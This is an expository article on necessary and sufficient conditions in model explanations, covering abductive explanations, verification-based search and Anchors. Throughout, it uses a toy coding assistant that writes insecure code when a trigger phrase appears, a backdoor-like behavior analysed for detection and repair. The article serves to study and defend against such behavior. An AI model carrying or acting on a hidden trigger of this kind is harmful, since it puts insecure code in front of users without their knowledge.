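# Necessary and Sufficient Conditions in Explanations of Model Behavior, and Their Use in AI Safety

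## What it means for a condition to be necessary or sufficient for a model's output

A condition is sufficient for an event if it guarantees that the event happens, and necessary if the event does not happen without it. Philosophers have long used these concepts to analyze definitions and causes, and researchers in explainable AI, which tries to explain the outputs of machine-learning models, now use them to build several kinds of explanation. In AI safety, they help describe behavior that a model shows on only some inputs. Suppose a developer finds that a coding assistant writes insecure code when a certain phrase appears in the request. The developer may conclude that the phrase is sufficient, meaning that the model always writes insecure code when the phrase appears, or that it is necessary, meaning that the model never writes insecure code without it. These claims need different evidence,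 and one can be true while the other is false.

The logical definitions of necessary and sufficient conditions treat a model as a function that takes values for a list of features and returns an output. One complete set of values is an instance, and the set of all instances is the feature space. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026) describe a classifier this way in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, and note that one could in principle write the function as a table with a row for each instance, though the table may be far too large in practice. The features of a language model may be the individual words of the prompt, or broader properties such as whether the request concerns code. Broad properties make explanations readable, but two prompts that agree on all of them may still get different outputs. Sampling causes a similar problem, since a language model can answer the same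 prompt differently on different runs. The logical definitions exclude both problems by assuming that each instance has exactly one output.

### The logical definitions

Let B be a behavior of the model, such as a harmful output, and let T be a condition on the input. T is sufficient for B if every input that satisfies T produces B, written T → B. T is necessary for B if every input that produces B satisfies T, written B → T. This is equivalent to its contrapositive, not-T → not-B, which means that B never occurs without T.

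The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* calls this the standard theory and lists some odd consequences, including that any truth counts as a necessary condition for everything. A condition for a model's output can therefore be necessary but useless. For example, every harmful output comes from a prompt with at least one character, which is not a fact anyone can act on.

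People often confuse T → B with B → T. *Specificity effects in reasoning with counterintuitive and arbitrary conditionals* (Gazzo Castañeda and Knauff, 2021) uses the example "if a person does sports, then the person loses weight". Taken literally, this makes sport sufficient for weight loss, but someone who has lost weight may not do sports, since they could have dieted instead. According to *Advanced Mathematical Study and the Development of Conditional Reasoning Skills* (Attridge and Inglis, 2013), when people are given an abstract rule "if p then q", about 75% invalidly infer p from q, and about 55% invalidly infer not-q from not-p. Only about 60% draw the valid contrapositive inference from not-q to not-p.

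Knowing about other causes helps people judge whether a condition is necessary. Gazzo Castañeda and Knauff review experiments in which people judged a cause less necessary if they could think of an alternative, such as dieting, and less sufficient if they could think of something that would block the effect, such as bad nutrition. Necessity is harder to judge for an unfamiliar model because nobody has a stock of alternative causes to consider.

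A condition can also be necessary without being sufficient. *Causal conditionals and counterfactuals* (Frosch and Byrne, 2012) gives the example of bushfires. Arson is not necessary for a bushfire, because sparks from a campfire can also start one. Dry vegetation is necessary but not sufficient, because it does not catch fire by itself.

### A model with three features

A very small model is enough to show how these notions come apart. Take a coding assistant with three yes-or-no features:

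- c = 1 if the request concerns code;
- t = 1 if a particular trigger phrase is present;
- r = 1 if a rare second cue is present.

The output is harmful if and only if (c and t) or r. Ignatiev and colleagues use the same function, with different variable names, as their worked example. We first assume that the features are independent, with P(c) = 0.5, P(t) = 0.01 and P(r) = 0.001. The last column of the table gives the expected number of each kind of input per million.

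| c | t | r | Output | Inputs per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | benign | 494,505 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | harmful | 495 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | benign | 4,995 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | harmful | 5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | benign | 494,505 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | harmful | 495 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | harmful | 4,995 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | harmful | 5 |

Suppose an investigator finds a harmful output at (c=1, t=1, r=0), by far the most common harmful case. The investigator deletes the trigger phrase and runs the model again on the resulting input, (1, 0, 0). The output is benign, so the phrase seems to have been needed for this particular harmful output. The phrase is not a necessary condition for harm in general, because the table has two harmful rows without it, (0, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 1). It is not sufficient either, since (0, 1, 0) is benign.

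The philosopher J. L. Mackie proposed in 1965 that a cause is at least an INUS condition: an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient. The trigger phrase is an INUS condition because it is not enough by itself, but it is a necessary part of the combination "code request plus phrase", which is enough to produce harm but is not the only way to produce it. This label does not settle what the investigator may conclude from the experiment. That depends on three choices that anyone defining a necessary or sufficient condition has to make.

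### One input or all inputs

An explanation is local if it concerns one instance and global if it concerns every instance in the feature space. The investigator established a local fact, that changing t alone changes the output at (1, 1, 0). In *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) define a feature as locally necessary if every set of features that guarantees the output at that instance includes it. They prove that this definition is equivalent to the investigator's test. By this definition, only t and c are locally necessary at (1, 1, 0), and only r is locally necessary at (1, 0, 1).

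Bassan and colleagues call a set of features a local sufficient reason if fixing those features at the instance's values keeps the output the same whatever values the other features take. (A minimal set of this kind is an abductive explanation.) At (1, 1, 0), the set {c, t} qualifies. Although the investigator found it by looking at one instance, the guarantee covers every input with c = 1 and t = 1, so it amounts to the global statement that a code request with the phrase always leads to harm. Local necessity, unlike local sufficiency, does not extend to other inputs in this way. The fact that t was needed at (1, 1, 0) implies nothing about inputs that never contained the phrase, which explains the apparent contradiction.

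Researchers define global necessity in different ways. For Bassan and colleagues, a feature is globally necessary if it is locally necessary at every instance, including benign ones. Calautti, Malizia and Molinaro (2025), in *On the Complexity of Global Necessary Reasons to Explain Classification*, define a global necessary reason for a class as a condition that every instance in that class satisfies, and they warn that the two notions are fundamentally different. If we remove the second cue from the example, the output is harmful only when c and t are both present. The presence of the phrase is then a global necessary reason for harm, but t is still not globally necessary in Bassan and colleagues' sense, because the phrase makes no difference on requests that do not concern code. The definition by Calautti and colleagues is the relevant one for preventing harm, and it matches B → T.

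What counts as a necessary condition also depends on the language used to state it. Calautti and colleagues allow conditions that join equalities and inequalities with "and", such as "feature 1 equals 1 and feature 2 equals feature 3". They exclude a general "or" because a condition could then list every instance in the class, which would be exact but unreadable. In the three-feature model, every equality or inequality that holds in all five harmful rows also holds for every other input, so their language can express only trivial necessary conditions for harm. If "or" is allowed, "t or r" is an informative necessary condition.

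Global claims are also harder to check. co-NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every no answer has a proof that a computer can check in time polynomial in the size of the question. Whether T is necessary for B is a co-NP question for any model that a computer can run quickly, because a single input that produces B without T proves that the answer is no. A yes answer has no comparably short proof in general. For multilayer perceptrons, a basic type of neural network, Calautti and colleagues proved that the problem is co-NP-complete, meaning it is as hard as any in that class.

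### Guarantees and probabilities

Since guarantees are hard to obtain, many definitions replace "always" with "usually". *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (Watson, Gultchin and colleagues, 2021) measures the sufficiency of a condition T for an output B by P(B | T), the share of inputs with T that produce B. It measures necessity by P(T | B), the share of inputs producing B that have T. The paper compares these to the precision and recall of a classifier that predicts B whenever it sees T.

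In the three-feature model, the trigger phrase has a precision of about 50%, because 5,005 of the 10,000 inputs that contain it produce harmful outputs. Its recall is about 83%, because inputs with the phrase produce 5,005 of the 5,995 harmful outputs in a million.

As Watson and colleagues point out, contraposition does not carry over to probabilities. B → T and not-T → not-B are the same claim, but P(T | B) and P(not-B | not-T) are different numbers. Here P(T | B) is 83%, while P(not-B | not-T) is 99.9%, since only 990 of the 990,000 inputs without the phrase lead to harm. About one harmful output in six occurs without the phrase, but someone who reads that 99.9% of inputs without it are safe may well think it is almost necessary for harm. The 99.9% is high mainly because harm is rare, since 99.4% of all inputs, including those with the phrase, get benign outputs.

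Any such number also depends on the distribution used to compute it. Bassan and colleagues use a completion count, the share of all possible values for the remaining features that leave the output unchanged. At (1, 1, 0), holding only t = 1 fixed leaves four completions, three of which are harmful, so the share is 75%. The figure was 50% under the starting distribution because that distribution makes r very rare, while the completion count gives both values of r equal weight. Both figures are correct, but they measure slightly different things. A logical guarantee over the whole feature space does not depend on the distribution, because it makes no reference to frequencies.

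### Observing a condition and setting it

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses the sentence "If Solange was present, it was a good seminar". This could be true because Solange's contributions make seminars good, or because Solange is good at picking seminars and says little in them. Attendance records could be the same in both cases, but inviting Solange would improve a seminar only in the first.

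Anyone with access to a trained model can easily set conditions as well as observe them, by editing the input and running the model again. *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity* (2026) takes this approach. It treats the input variables as causes with no causes of their own and the model's output as the effect, so an intervention means setting the input to chosen values and recording the output. It does not model how the features came to occur together in the world.

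Under the starting distribution the features are independent, so observing t gives the same probabilities as setting it. Suppose instead that the second cue appears only with the trigger phrase, perhaps because one piece of software inserts both, while the rates P(t) and P(r) stay the same. Every harmful output in the logs then comes from an input with the phrase, so the phrase has 100% recall. But if the operator removes the phrase from every input and changes nothing else, the 1,000 inputs per million that contain the second cue still produce harm, so the phrase was not necessary for harm on those inputs.

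Designers of explanation methods have made this type of mistake too. Many methods score a feature by estimating what the model would output without it, using substitute values from data. These can be values that tend to occur with the remaining features, or values drawn without regard to them. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that only the second option is an intervention and that it is the right way to drop a feature, contrary to the theoretical justification of SHAP, a software package for such scores. Interventions may, however, create inputs that no ordinary user would send, such as the second cue without the phrase. This may be a defect when the purpose is to describe ordinary traffic, but not when it is to anticipate attackers, who can send whatever input works.

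Judea Pearl's probabilities of causation combine observation with intervention, because they concern how an observed case would have turned out if the cause had been different.

### Reproducing a harm and preventing it

A tester who wants to study a failure needs a sufficient condition. For self-driving vehicles that crash in a test, *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (2026) defines a sufficient explanation as a minimal set of obstacles that reproduces the crash when placed on an otherwise empty track. The tester can then discard the rest of the scene. Similarly, the coding assistant produces the harmful output every time it receives a code request plus the phrase, so an engineer can use that combination to check whether a repair has worked.

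An operator who wants to prevent the failure needs a necessary condition. Calautti and colleagues note that violating a global necessary reason for an undesirable class always avoids that class. Violating a sufficient condition does not guarantee this. If the operator of the coding assistant removes the trigger phrase from all inputs under the starting distribution, harmful outputs fall from 5,995 to 1,000 per million. Refusing every input that contains the phrase or the second cue would prevent all harmful outputs, but would also mean refusing 4,995 harmless requests per million.

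OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a real, harmless case of the same kind. Several of the company's models had begun to frequently mention goblins and similar creatures in their metaphors. A "Nerdy" personality setting accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, almost 80 times as many mentions per response as without the setting. This is strong evidence of a connection, but a third of the mentions occurred without the setting, so it could not have been a necessary condition. Mentions fell in GPT-5.4 Thinking when OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, then rose again in GPT-5.5, which had never offered that personality.

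OpenAI had many examples of the behavior without the suspected trigger, but testers studying a rarer behavior may have none. If a model produces harmful output on about 1 in 1,000 inputs that lack the trigger phrase, a tester who draws 1,000 of these inputs at random from the starting distribution has a 37% chance of seeing no harmful output. The tester could easily mistake that result for proof that the phrase is necessary.

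## Abductive explanations: features that guarantee an output

An abductive explanation lists features of one input whose values are enough to guarantee the model's output. *Slice and Explain* (Queiroz, Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) describes a neural network that approves a loan for a 30-year-old applicant who has a job, a good loan history and an income of 5,000. If the network approves every employed applicant with a good loan history, whatever their age and income, then employment and loan history can explain the approval.

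### Definition

Write f for the model, F for its feature space and v for the instance to explain. A set of features S is sufficient for the output f(v) if:

for all x in F: if xᵢ = vᵢ for every feature i in S, then f(x) = f(v).

An abductive explanation (AXp) is a set of features that meets this condition but would stop meeting it if we removed any one of them. This second requirement is called minimality. Without it, the set of all features would always qualify, because v is the only input that matches v on every feature.

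Removing one feature at a time is enough to check whether any smaller part of S is sufficient. Adding a feature to a sufficient set narrows the group of inputs that the condition covers, so the larger set is also sufficient. If a smaller part of S were sufficient, then S without some single feature would be sufficient too.

An AXp guarantees the output for all inputs that match it, whereas some explanations rest only on a sample of inputs. In *Delivering Trustworthy AI through Formal XAI*, Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2022) describe two friends who apply to the same bank. The bank rejects one, giving as its reasons an age between 30 and 45 and an income between 50,000 and 70,000, and approves the other for the same reasons. They report that earlier experiments found explanations compatible with two different outputs in up to 99.7% of cases for some datasets and models. This cannot happen with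 AXps, because if one input satisfied the AXps of two different outputs, the model would have to give both outputs for it.

### From prime implicants to AXps

The idea comes from work on simplifying logical formulas, where the philosopher W. V. Quine introduced the term "prime implicant" in the 1950s. A conjunction such as "c and t" is an implicant of a formula if the formula is true whenever the conjunction is. It is a prime implicant if no shorter part of it is also an implicant. The formula for harm in the three-feature model, (c and t) or r, has two prime implicants, "c and t" and "r". The AXps of a harmful output are the prime implicants that the input satisfies.

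Shih, Choi and Darwiche applied this to machine learning in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2018), and their explanations became known as PI-explanations. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva applied the same notion to neural networks in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (2019). Abduction is reasoning from an observation to a hypothesis that would explain it. Here the observation is the output, and the hypothesis is a set of feature values that guarantees it. Darwiche and Hirth called the same explanations "sufficient reasons" in *On the Reasons Behind Decisions* (2020).

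Marques-Silva and Ignatiev treat the three names as synonyms, but some authors, including Bassan, Amir and Katz, also use "sufficient reason" for sets that are not minimal, so each paper's definition needs checking. Marques-Silva's 2022 survey, *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, traces the field to two research teams that worked independently, and reports that their first experiments raised doubts about whether the approach was practical.

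### The deletion algorithm

The standard way to find an AXp starts with all the features and tries to do without each one in turn:

1. Fix every feature at its value in v.
2. Choose a feature and free it, so that it can take any value.
3. Search for an input that agrees with v on all the fixed features but gets a different output.
4. If there is such an input, fix the feature again. If there is none, leave it free.
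5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for each remaining feature. The features that are still fixed at the end form an AXp.

One pass is enough because later steps only free more features, so a feature that had to stay fixed early on would still have to stay fixed at the end. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev trace the algorithm to early-1990s work on finding contradictions in sets of constraints. They also mention an argument that the algorithm is implicit in John Stuart Mill's *A System of Logic* (1843).

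The harmful output at (c=1, t=1, r=0) can be explained by trying the features in the order c, t, r. Freeing c allows the input (0, 1, 0), which is benign, so c must stay fixed. Freeing t allows (1, 0, 0), which is also benign, so t must stay fixed too. Freeing r adds only (1, 1, 1), which is harmful, so r can stay free. The result is {c, t}, and any other order would give the same result because this is the only AXp at (1, 1, 0).

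At (1, 1, 1), the result depends on the order in which the algorithm tries to free the features. If it starts with c, it can free c and then t, because r = 1 alone guarantees harm, and the result is {r}. If it starts with r, it can free r because c and t together guarantee harm. It must then keep both, and the result is {c, t}.

Both sets are correct AXps, since an AXp has to be sufficient for the output but not necessary. Running the algorithm once returns only one of them. An investigator who gets {c, t} might conclude that the trigger phrase caused the harm, but removing the phrase would leave the output harmful because the second cue is still there.

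The algorithm cannot test the features separately and then free all those that seem irrelevant. At the same input, (1, 1, 1), freeing any one feature leaves the output harmful, but freeing all three allows a benign output. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) points out that if freeing a feature can change the output even when all the others are fixed, that feature belongs in every AXp, so a program can safely add all such features at once. These are the locally necessary features that Bassan, Amir and Katz defined, and there are none at (1, 1, 1).

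### Minimal and smallest

An AXp is subset-minimal, which means that no proper subset of it is sufficient. It may still be larger than another AXp for the same output. At (1, 1, 1), {c, t} and {r} are both AXps, but {r} is smaller.

Finding a smallest AXp is harder than finding any AXp. For decision trees, which classify an input through a series of tests on its features, Marques-Silva and Ignatiev cite an algorithm that finds one AXp in polynomial time and a proof that finding a smallest one is NP-hard. The extra computation may bring little benefit, since they report that early experiments showed no significant reduction in size.

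However, the order in which the algorithm tries the features can greatly affect the size of the explanation. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) compared three orders on a network that recognizes handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset, whose images have 784 pixels. The explanations averaged 153 pixels when the algorithm started with the pixels to which the network was least sensitive, and 231 when it followed the order of the pixels in the image.

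Even models that people consider easy to read can give needlessly long explanations. Suppose a decision tree for the three-feature model first tests whether the trigger phrase is present and, if it is not, whether the second cue is. The path to a harmful output is "no phrase, and second cue", although the second cue alone is enough. According to Marques-Silva and Ignatiev, experiments often found this kind of redundancy in more than 80% of decision tree paths.

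### The search for a different output

Step 3 of the algorithm, the search for an input with a different output, takes nearly all the computation. For the three-feature model we can look through the table, but a 784-pixel image has far too many variants to check one by one. This search is a neural-network verification problem. A verification program takes a network, a set of allowed inputs and an unwanted output, and either finds an allowed input that produces the unwanted output or proves that none exists. The deletion algorithm has to solve one such problem for every feature to find a single AXp.

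Many networks consist of ReLU units, which compute a weighted sum of their inputs and output either the sum or zero, whichever is larger. One such unit is enough for the three-feature model. Let y = c + t + 2r − 1.5 and a = max(y, 0), and let the output be harmful if a > 0. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev show how to encode a similar network for a solver, a program that finds values satisfying a list of constraints. In our case the encoding is:

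- y = a − s, where a and s cannot be negative;
- z is 0 or 1;
- if z = 1 then a = 0, and if z = 0 then s = 0.

The variable z indicates whether the unit is off. To test whether r can be free at (1, 1, 0), we add the constraints c = 1, t = 1 and a = 0, where a = 0 makes the output benign. The first line then becomes 0.5 + 2r = −s, which has no solution because neither r nor s can be negative, so r can be free. To test t, we set c = 1, r = 0 and a = 0, and get t − 0.5 = −s. The solution t = 0, s = 0.5 gives a benign input, so t must stay fixed.

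Each ReLU unit adds a variable like z, which doubles the number of possible combinations. Solvers can usually rule out many combinations at once, but this isn't guaranteed. Deciding whether an input with a different output exists is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so deciding whether a set of features is sufficient is co-NP-complete.

Until recently, many researchers would have said that such problems probably need exponential time, usually because of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It said that 3-SAT, a basic problem about satisfying logical formulas, cannot be solved in less than exponential time. As Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026), OpenAI's AI refuted this hypothesis with a computer-checked proof. The co-NP-completeness result still stands because it only compares the difficulty of problems. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any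 co-NP-complete problem.

The refutation does not necessarily make AXps fast to compute either. The running time of the new algorithms, such as the one in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, October 2026), grows more slowly than any exponential function of the number of variables in the formula. But a formula that describes a network needs variables for the network's internal units as well as its inputs, so trying every input could still be faster for a large network with few inputs.

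Worst-case results may also be a poor guide to practice. Marques-Silva notes that solvers routinely handle logical formulas with millions of variables, even though deciding satisfiability is NP-complete. Finding AXps for random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, is also hard in theory, but programs do it quickly even for large forests. Finding them for neural networks has been much harder.

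### Explanations that cover the whole feature space

One way to save time is to skip the solver when a rough calculation is enough. Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification*, calculate a range for each unit's output from the ranges of its inputs, layer by layer. In the three-feature model, if c = 1, t = 1 and r can take any value from 0 to 1, then y lies between 0.5 and 2.5. The output is always harmful, so r can be left free without calling the solver.

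These ranges are often too wide, because the calculation ignores that two units may depend on the same input and so cannot both reach their extremes together. Ranges that are too wide can prevent the program from showing that a feature is irrelevant, but they never make a relevant feature appear irrelevant. When the calculation fails, the program passes the problem and the ranges to a solver. The ranges often determine in advance whether a unit is on or off.

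Gomes and colleagues tested this on networks with 3 to 8 layers of 3 to 16 neurons. For a network with six layers of 12 neurons that classified small images of digits, the time for 180 explanations fell from 3,505 to 376 seconds. For an MNIST network with six layers of eight neurons, the time for 20 explanations fell from 9,171 to 2,513 seconds, or about two minutes each. On some smaller networks, the calculation took more time than it saved. Queiroz and colleagues split the range of a feature in half and simplified the network separately for each half, which reduced the time by up to 40% for deeper networks but often increased it for smaller ones.

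These explanations hold for every input in the feature space, but the networks have fewer than a hundred neurons.

### Explanations that cover a small region

Most researchers who work with larger networks consider only inputs close to the instance. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again*, define a distance-restricted AXp by adding a condition to the usual definition:

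for all x in F: if xᵢ = vᵢ for every i in S, and the distance from x to v is at most ε, then f(x) = f(v).

The inputs within distance ε of v form a "ball" around it. An input in the ball whose output differs from v's is called an adversarial example. Any program that can reliably find adversarial examples, or prove that there are none, can therefore carry out step 3 of the deletion algorithm. If the program runs out of time on a feature, the algorithm keeps that feature fixed. The final set is still sufficient within the ball, but it may not be minimal.

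According to Huang and Marques-Silva, earlier methods that covered the whole feature space could handle about 20 ReLU units. By covering only part of that space, Huang and Marques-Silva computed explanations for networks with 300 units, taken from a system that advises aircraft on how to avoid collisions. These networks have only five input features, so each explanation needed five searches.

The restriction makes the guarantee much weaker. Huang and Marques-Silva describe a model with three numerical features that outputs 1 if x₁ is between 0 and 2 and 4x₁ is at least x₂ + x₃. At (1, 1, 1), the only AXp for the whole feature space contains all three features, since a large enough change to any of them changes the output. If the changes can add up to at most 1, x₁ alone is sufficient. The features x₂ and x₃ are still relevant to the model, but small changes to them do not affect the output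 when x₁ = 1.

An explanation can even be empty. For the coding assistant at (1, 1, 1), suppose the ball contains all inputs that differ from this one in at most one feature. Every input in the ball is harmful, so no feature has to be fixed and the AXp is the empty set. This proves that the output is stable throughout the ball, but does not show which features produce it. Boumazouza and colleagues average their results only over images for which the network's output is not stable throughout the ball.

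Unlike an AXp for the whole feature space, which is a general rule, a distance-restricted AXp applies only to near-copies of one input. It may fail for a different code request that contains the same phrase.

### Recent progress and its limits

Bassan, Elboher and colleagues speed up the search by replacing the network with a smaller one. They merge neurons that behave similarly and track the largest error this could cause, so the small network produces a range that always contains the original output. If a set of features is sufficient for the small network, it is also sufficient for the original. If it is not sufficient for the small network, the program runs the original network on the input that seemed to change the output. If the original's output changes, the feature being tested must stay fixed. Otherwise the program restores some of the merged neurons and tries again.

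*FAME* uses ranges to free many features at once. It calculates how much each feature could contribute to a change in the output, and frees a group only if the group's combined contribution is too small to change the output. Then it recalculates the ranges with the remaining features and looks for another group. The result is always sufficient, but may include unnecessary features because the ranges are too wide. An exact solver can remove these if the network is small enough.

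The table compares average results before and after each improvement. For the methods restricted to a ball, the third column gives the largest change to a pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. The times in different rows are not directly comparable because the computers and settings differed.

| Method | Task and network | Largest change | Time per explanation | Pixels in explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
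| Bound propagation | MNIST, 6 layers of 8 neurons | any | 459 s → 126 s | same before and after |
| Abstraction-refinement | MNIST, 7 hidden layers of 200 neurons | 0.01 | 208 s → 122 s | 409 → 204 of 784, with a limit of 100 s |
| Abstraction-refinement | Traffic signs, convolutional network | 0.01 | 6.5 h → 2.8 h | 502 → 231 of 1,024, with a limit of 10,000 s |
| FAME with exact solver | MNIST, 2 hidden layers of 10 neurons | 0.05 | 13.9 s → 13.7 s | 280 → 224 of 784 |
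| FAME with exact solver | MNIST, convolutional network | 0.05 | 57 s → 34 s | 160 → 114 of 784 |

*FAME* did not always find smaller explanations. On a fully connected network for traffic signs, the average size rose from 313 to 333, though the time fell from 56 to 9 seconds.

The largest network on which Boumazouza and colleagues report results is ResNet-2B, a small version of a common image-recognition design, with five convolutional layers. Exact methods ran out of time or memory on it. *FAME* took about 32 minutes per image on a powerful graphics processor, with each pixel value allowed to change by at most 2/255. It freed an average of 476 of the 1,024 pixels in one configuration and 241 in another, so the average explanation still contained more than half of the image. All these networks are tiny compared with current language models, which have billions of parameters.

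Methods that estimate sufficiency by sampling are much faster. In tests by Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, one such method, Anchors, took about half a second per MNIST image, but only 25% of the sets it produced were provably sufficient within the ball. The share was lower on the other two image datasets.

### Explanations that are too large or too narrow

A list of 204 pixels is hard for a person to use, even if a picture of them helps. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev acknowledge this, citing the psychologist George Miller's finding that people can hold only about seven items in mind. An explanation's size also depends on the largest input change allowed, which has little to do with the model's reasoning. When Bassan, Elboher and colleagues raised this limit on MNIST from 0.007 to 0.012, the average explanation grew from 59 to 219 pixels. Without knowing the limit, a reader cannot tell whether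 an explanation is short because the model is simple or because only small changes were allowed.

Allowing the output to change for a small share of inputs can shorten explanations, but it removes the guarantee. Calculating that share exactly is also harder than checking for a single exception.

A related complaint is that an AXp fixes features at exact values. For example, a rule about patients exactly 1.825 metres tall applies to almost nobody. In *Delivering Inflated Explanations*, Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2023) first find an AXp and then widen each value into the largest range, or set of values, for which the guarantee still holds. In their example, a student's final score is either a weighted average of quiz, exam and homework marks or the mark for an optional project, whichever is higher. A score of at least 7 but below 9 earns a B. One student's marks of 5 on the quiz and 8 on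 the project guarantee a B whatever the other marks are. The wider rule is that a quiz mark up to 6.6 and a project mark between 7 and 8.8 guarantee a B. This rule covers many more students, and Izza and colleagues report that finding it takes little more computation than finding the AXp.

Wider ranges would not help with the coding assistant, because each of its features has only two values. They might help if one feature were the length of the prompt.

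### Impossible inputs

The definition of an AXp covers every combination of feature values, including some that may never occur. For a model that predicts a disease, these could include a patient who is both male and pregnant, and an AXp may include a feature only because it rules out such cases. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev list this problem among the field's open challenges.

The usual reply is to add domain constraints, which are rules that say which inputs are possible. If C(x) means that x satisfies the constraints, the definition becomes:

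for all x in F: if C(x) holds and xᵢ = vᵢ for every i in S, then f(x) = f(v).

The distance-restricted AXp is a special case in which the constraint C(x) requires x to be close to v. Other constraints can describe how features depend on each other throughout the feature space, so the explanation remains a general rule about possible inputs.

Suppose the trigger phrase in our example is a piece of code, so any request containing it concerns code. Then t = 1 implies c = 1, and the inputs (0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1) are impossible. At (1, 1, 0) the AXp shrinks from {c, t} to {t}, because every possible input with the phrase is harmful. The phrase is now sufficient for harm on its own, although the model has not changed. This guarantee depends on the constraint, and an attacker may find a way to send an input that was assumed to be impossible.

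Gorji and Rubin developed this approach in *Sufficient Reasons for Classifier Decisions in the Presence of Domain Constraints* (2022). They treat the model as a function with no output for impossible inputs, and prove that the resulting explanations are never longer, and sometimes shorter, than those that ignore the constraints.

Dependence between features can also produce many redundant explanations, an effect Cooper and Amgoud consider in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers Under Constraints* (2023). If the assistant had another feature that always equaled c, for example, then at (1, 1, 0) either feature could be combined with t to form an AXp, and both AXps would cover the same possible inputs. Cooper and Amgoud propose comparing explanations by the inputs they cover to discard the redundant ones.

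The constraint that pregnant patients are not male is easy to write down, but no list of such constraints exists for ordinary images or text.

### Features in text

Explaining a model's output on text requires deciding what the features are, and each choice changes what the explanation guarantees. It also requires deciding when two outputs count as the same. For the coding assistant, f could be the language model, run without random sampling, followed by a test of whether the code is insecure.

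The most direct choice is to treat each position in the prompt as a feature whose value is a token (a word or word fragment). With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ prompts of 20 tokens, most of them nonsense. An AXp would have to guarantee the output for all prompts that share its fixed tokens. Since the free positions could contain a phrase like "do not write any code", an AXp for a harmful output would probably include most of the prompt. It would also not cover longer prompts, or prompts in which the same words appear in other positions.

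We could instead treat each word of a particular prompt as either present or deleted. A 20-word prompt then has about a million variants, so it may be possible to run the model on all of them without a solver. The guarantee covers only these variants. If the trigger phrase is sufficient in this sense, the output stays harmful whichever other words we delete, but it might change if we added a word.

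Verification researchers usually work with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent text. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues applied their method to a small network that classifies medical questions, allowing small changes to the embedding. The explanations contained 6.7 features on average and took less than a second to compute. But each feature is a number in the embedding with no obvious meaning to a reader, and a slightly altered embedding may not correspond to any sentence.

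If the features are broad properties such as c, t and r, a guarantee has to cover every prompt with those properties. The claim "a code request with the phrase always leads to harm" is false if even one such request, however it is worded, gets a safe answer. Running the model once per row of the table cannot rule this out, because each row stands for a huge number of prompts.

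## Anchors: rules that hold with high probability

A rule that covers a huge number of prompts is easier to check if it may have exceptions, because we can then test a sample of the prompts instead of all of them. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) proposes such rules. An anchor is a condition on the input under which the model nearly always gives the same output. In one of the paper's examples, a model labels the film review "This movie is not bad" as positive, and the anchor is the presence of the words "not" and "bad". If a similar sentence contains both words, the model will probably label it positive too.

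### Definition

Let f be the model and x the instance to explain. A rule A is a set of conditions on the features, all of which x satisfies. The definition also needs a distribution D of perturbed inputs, which are altered versions of x. The precision of the rule is the probability that an input z drawn from D gets the same output as x, given that z satisfies A:

prec(A) = P(f(z) = f(x) | z satisfies A).

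The rule is an anchor if its precision is at least a chosen threshold τ, which Ribeiro and colleagues set to 0.95. Its coverage is the probability that an input drawn from D satisfies A. If several rules reach the threshold, the one with the highest coverage is the best explanation, because it applies to the most inputs.

The program draws perturbed inputs differently for each type of data. For tables, it takes rows from a dataset and overwrites the features that the rule mentions, so it sets the rule's conditions instead of selecting rows that already meet them. For text, it replaces words outside the rule with random words of the same part of speech, favoring words with similar meanings. For images, it keeps some regions and covers the rest with another picture.

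### The search for an anchor

The number of possible rules grows exponentially with the number of features, so the program builds rules up one condition at a time:

1. Start with the empty rule, which applies to every input.
2. Form candidate rules by adding one more condition that x satisfies.
3. For each candidate, draw perturbed inputs that satisfy it, run the model on them and estimate the precision.
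4. Keep the candidates with the highest estimated precision.
5. Record any candidate that reaches the threshold, then repeat from step 2 with the candidates that were kept.

The simplest version of the search keeps one candidate per round and stops at the first anchor. Ribeiro and colleagues recommend a version that keeps ten and returns the anchor with the highest coverage. It can discard any candidate with lower coverage than the best anchor so far, because adding conditions never increases coverage. The search always ends, because a rule that fixes every feature of x has a precision of 100%.

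Running the model equally often for every candidate rule would waste runs on obviously poor ones. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore treat step 3 as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler has to find the best of several slot machines by playing them. Each candidate rule is a machine, and each play is one run of the model, with a reward of 1 if the output matches f(x) and 0 otherwise. They use the KL-LUCB algorithm, which keeps a confidence interval for the precision of each rule. At each step, it takes one more sample for the rule with the highest estimated precision and one for whichever other rule has the highest upper limit. It stops when that upper limit is no more than a tolerance ε above the lower limit of the rule with the highest estimate.

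The chosen rule's precision is within ε of the best candidate's with probability at least 1 − δ. Ribeiro and colleagues used ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. The program then checks whether the rule is an anchor, sampling more if needed until the confidence interval for its precision lies entirely above or below τ. This check is meant to ensure that a rule accepted as an anchor has a precision of at least τ with probability at least 1 − δ.

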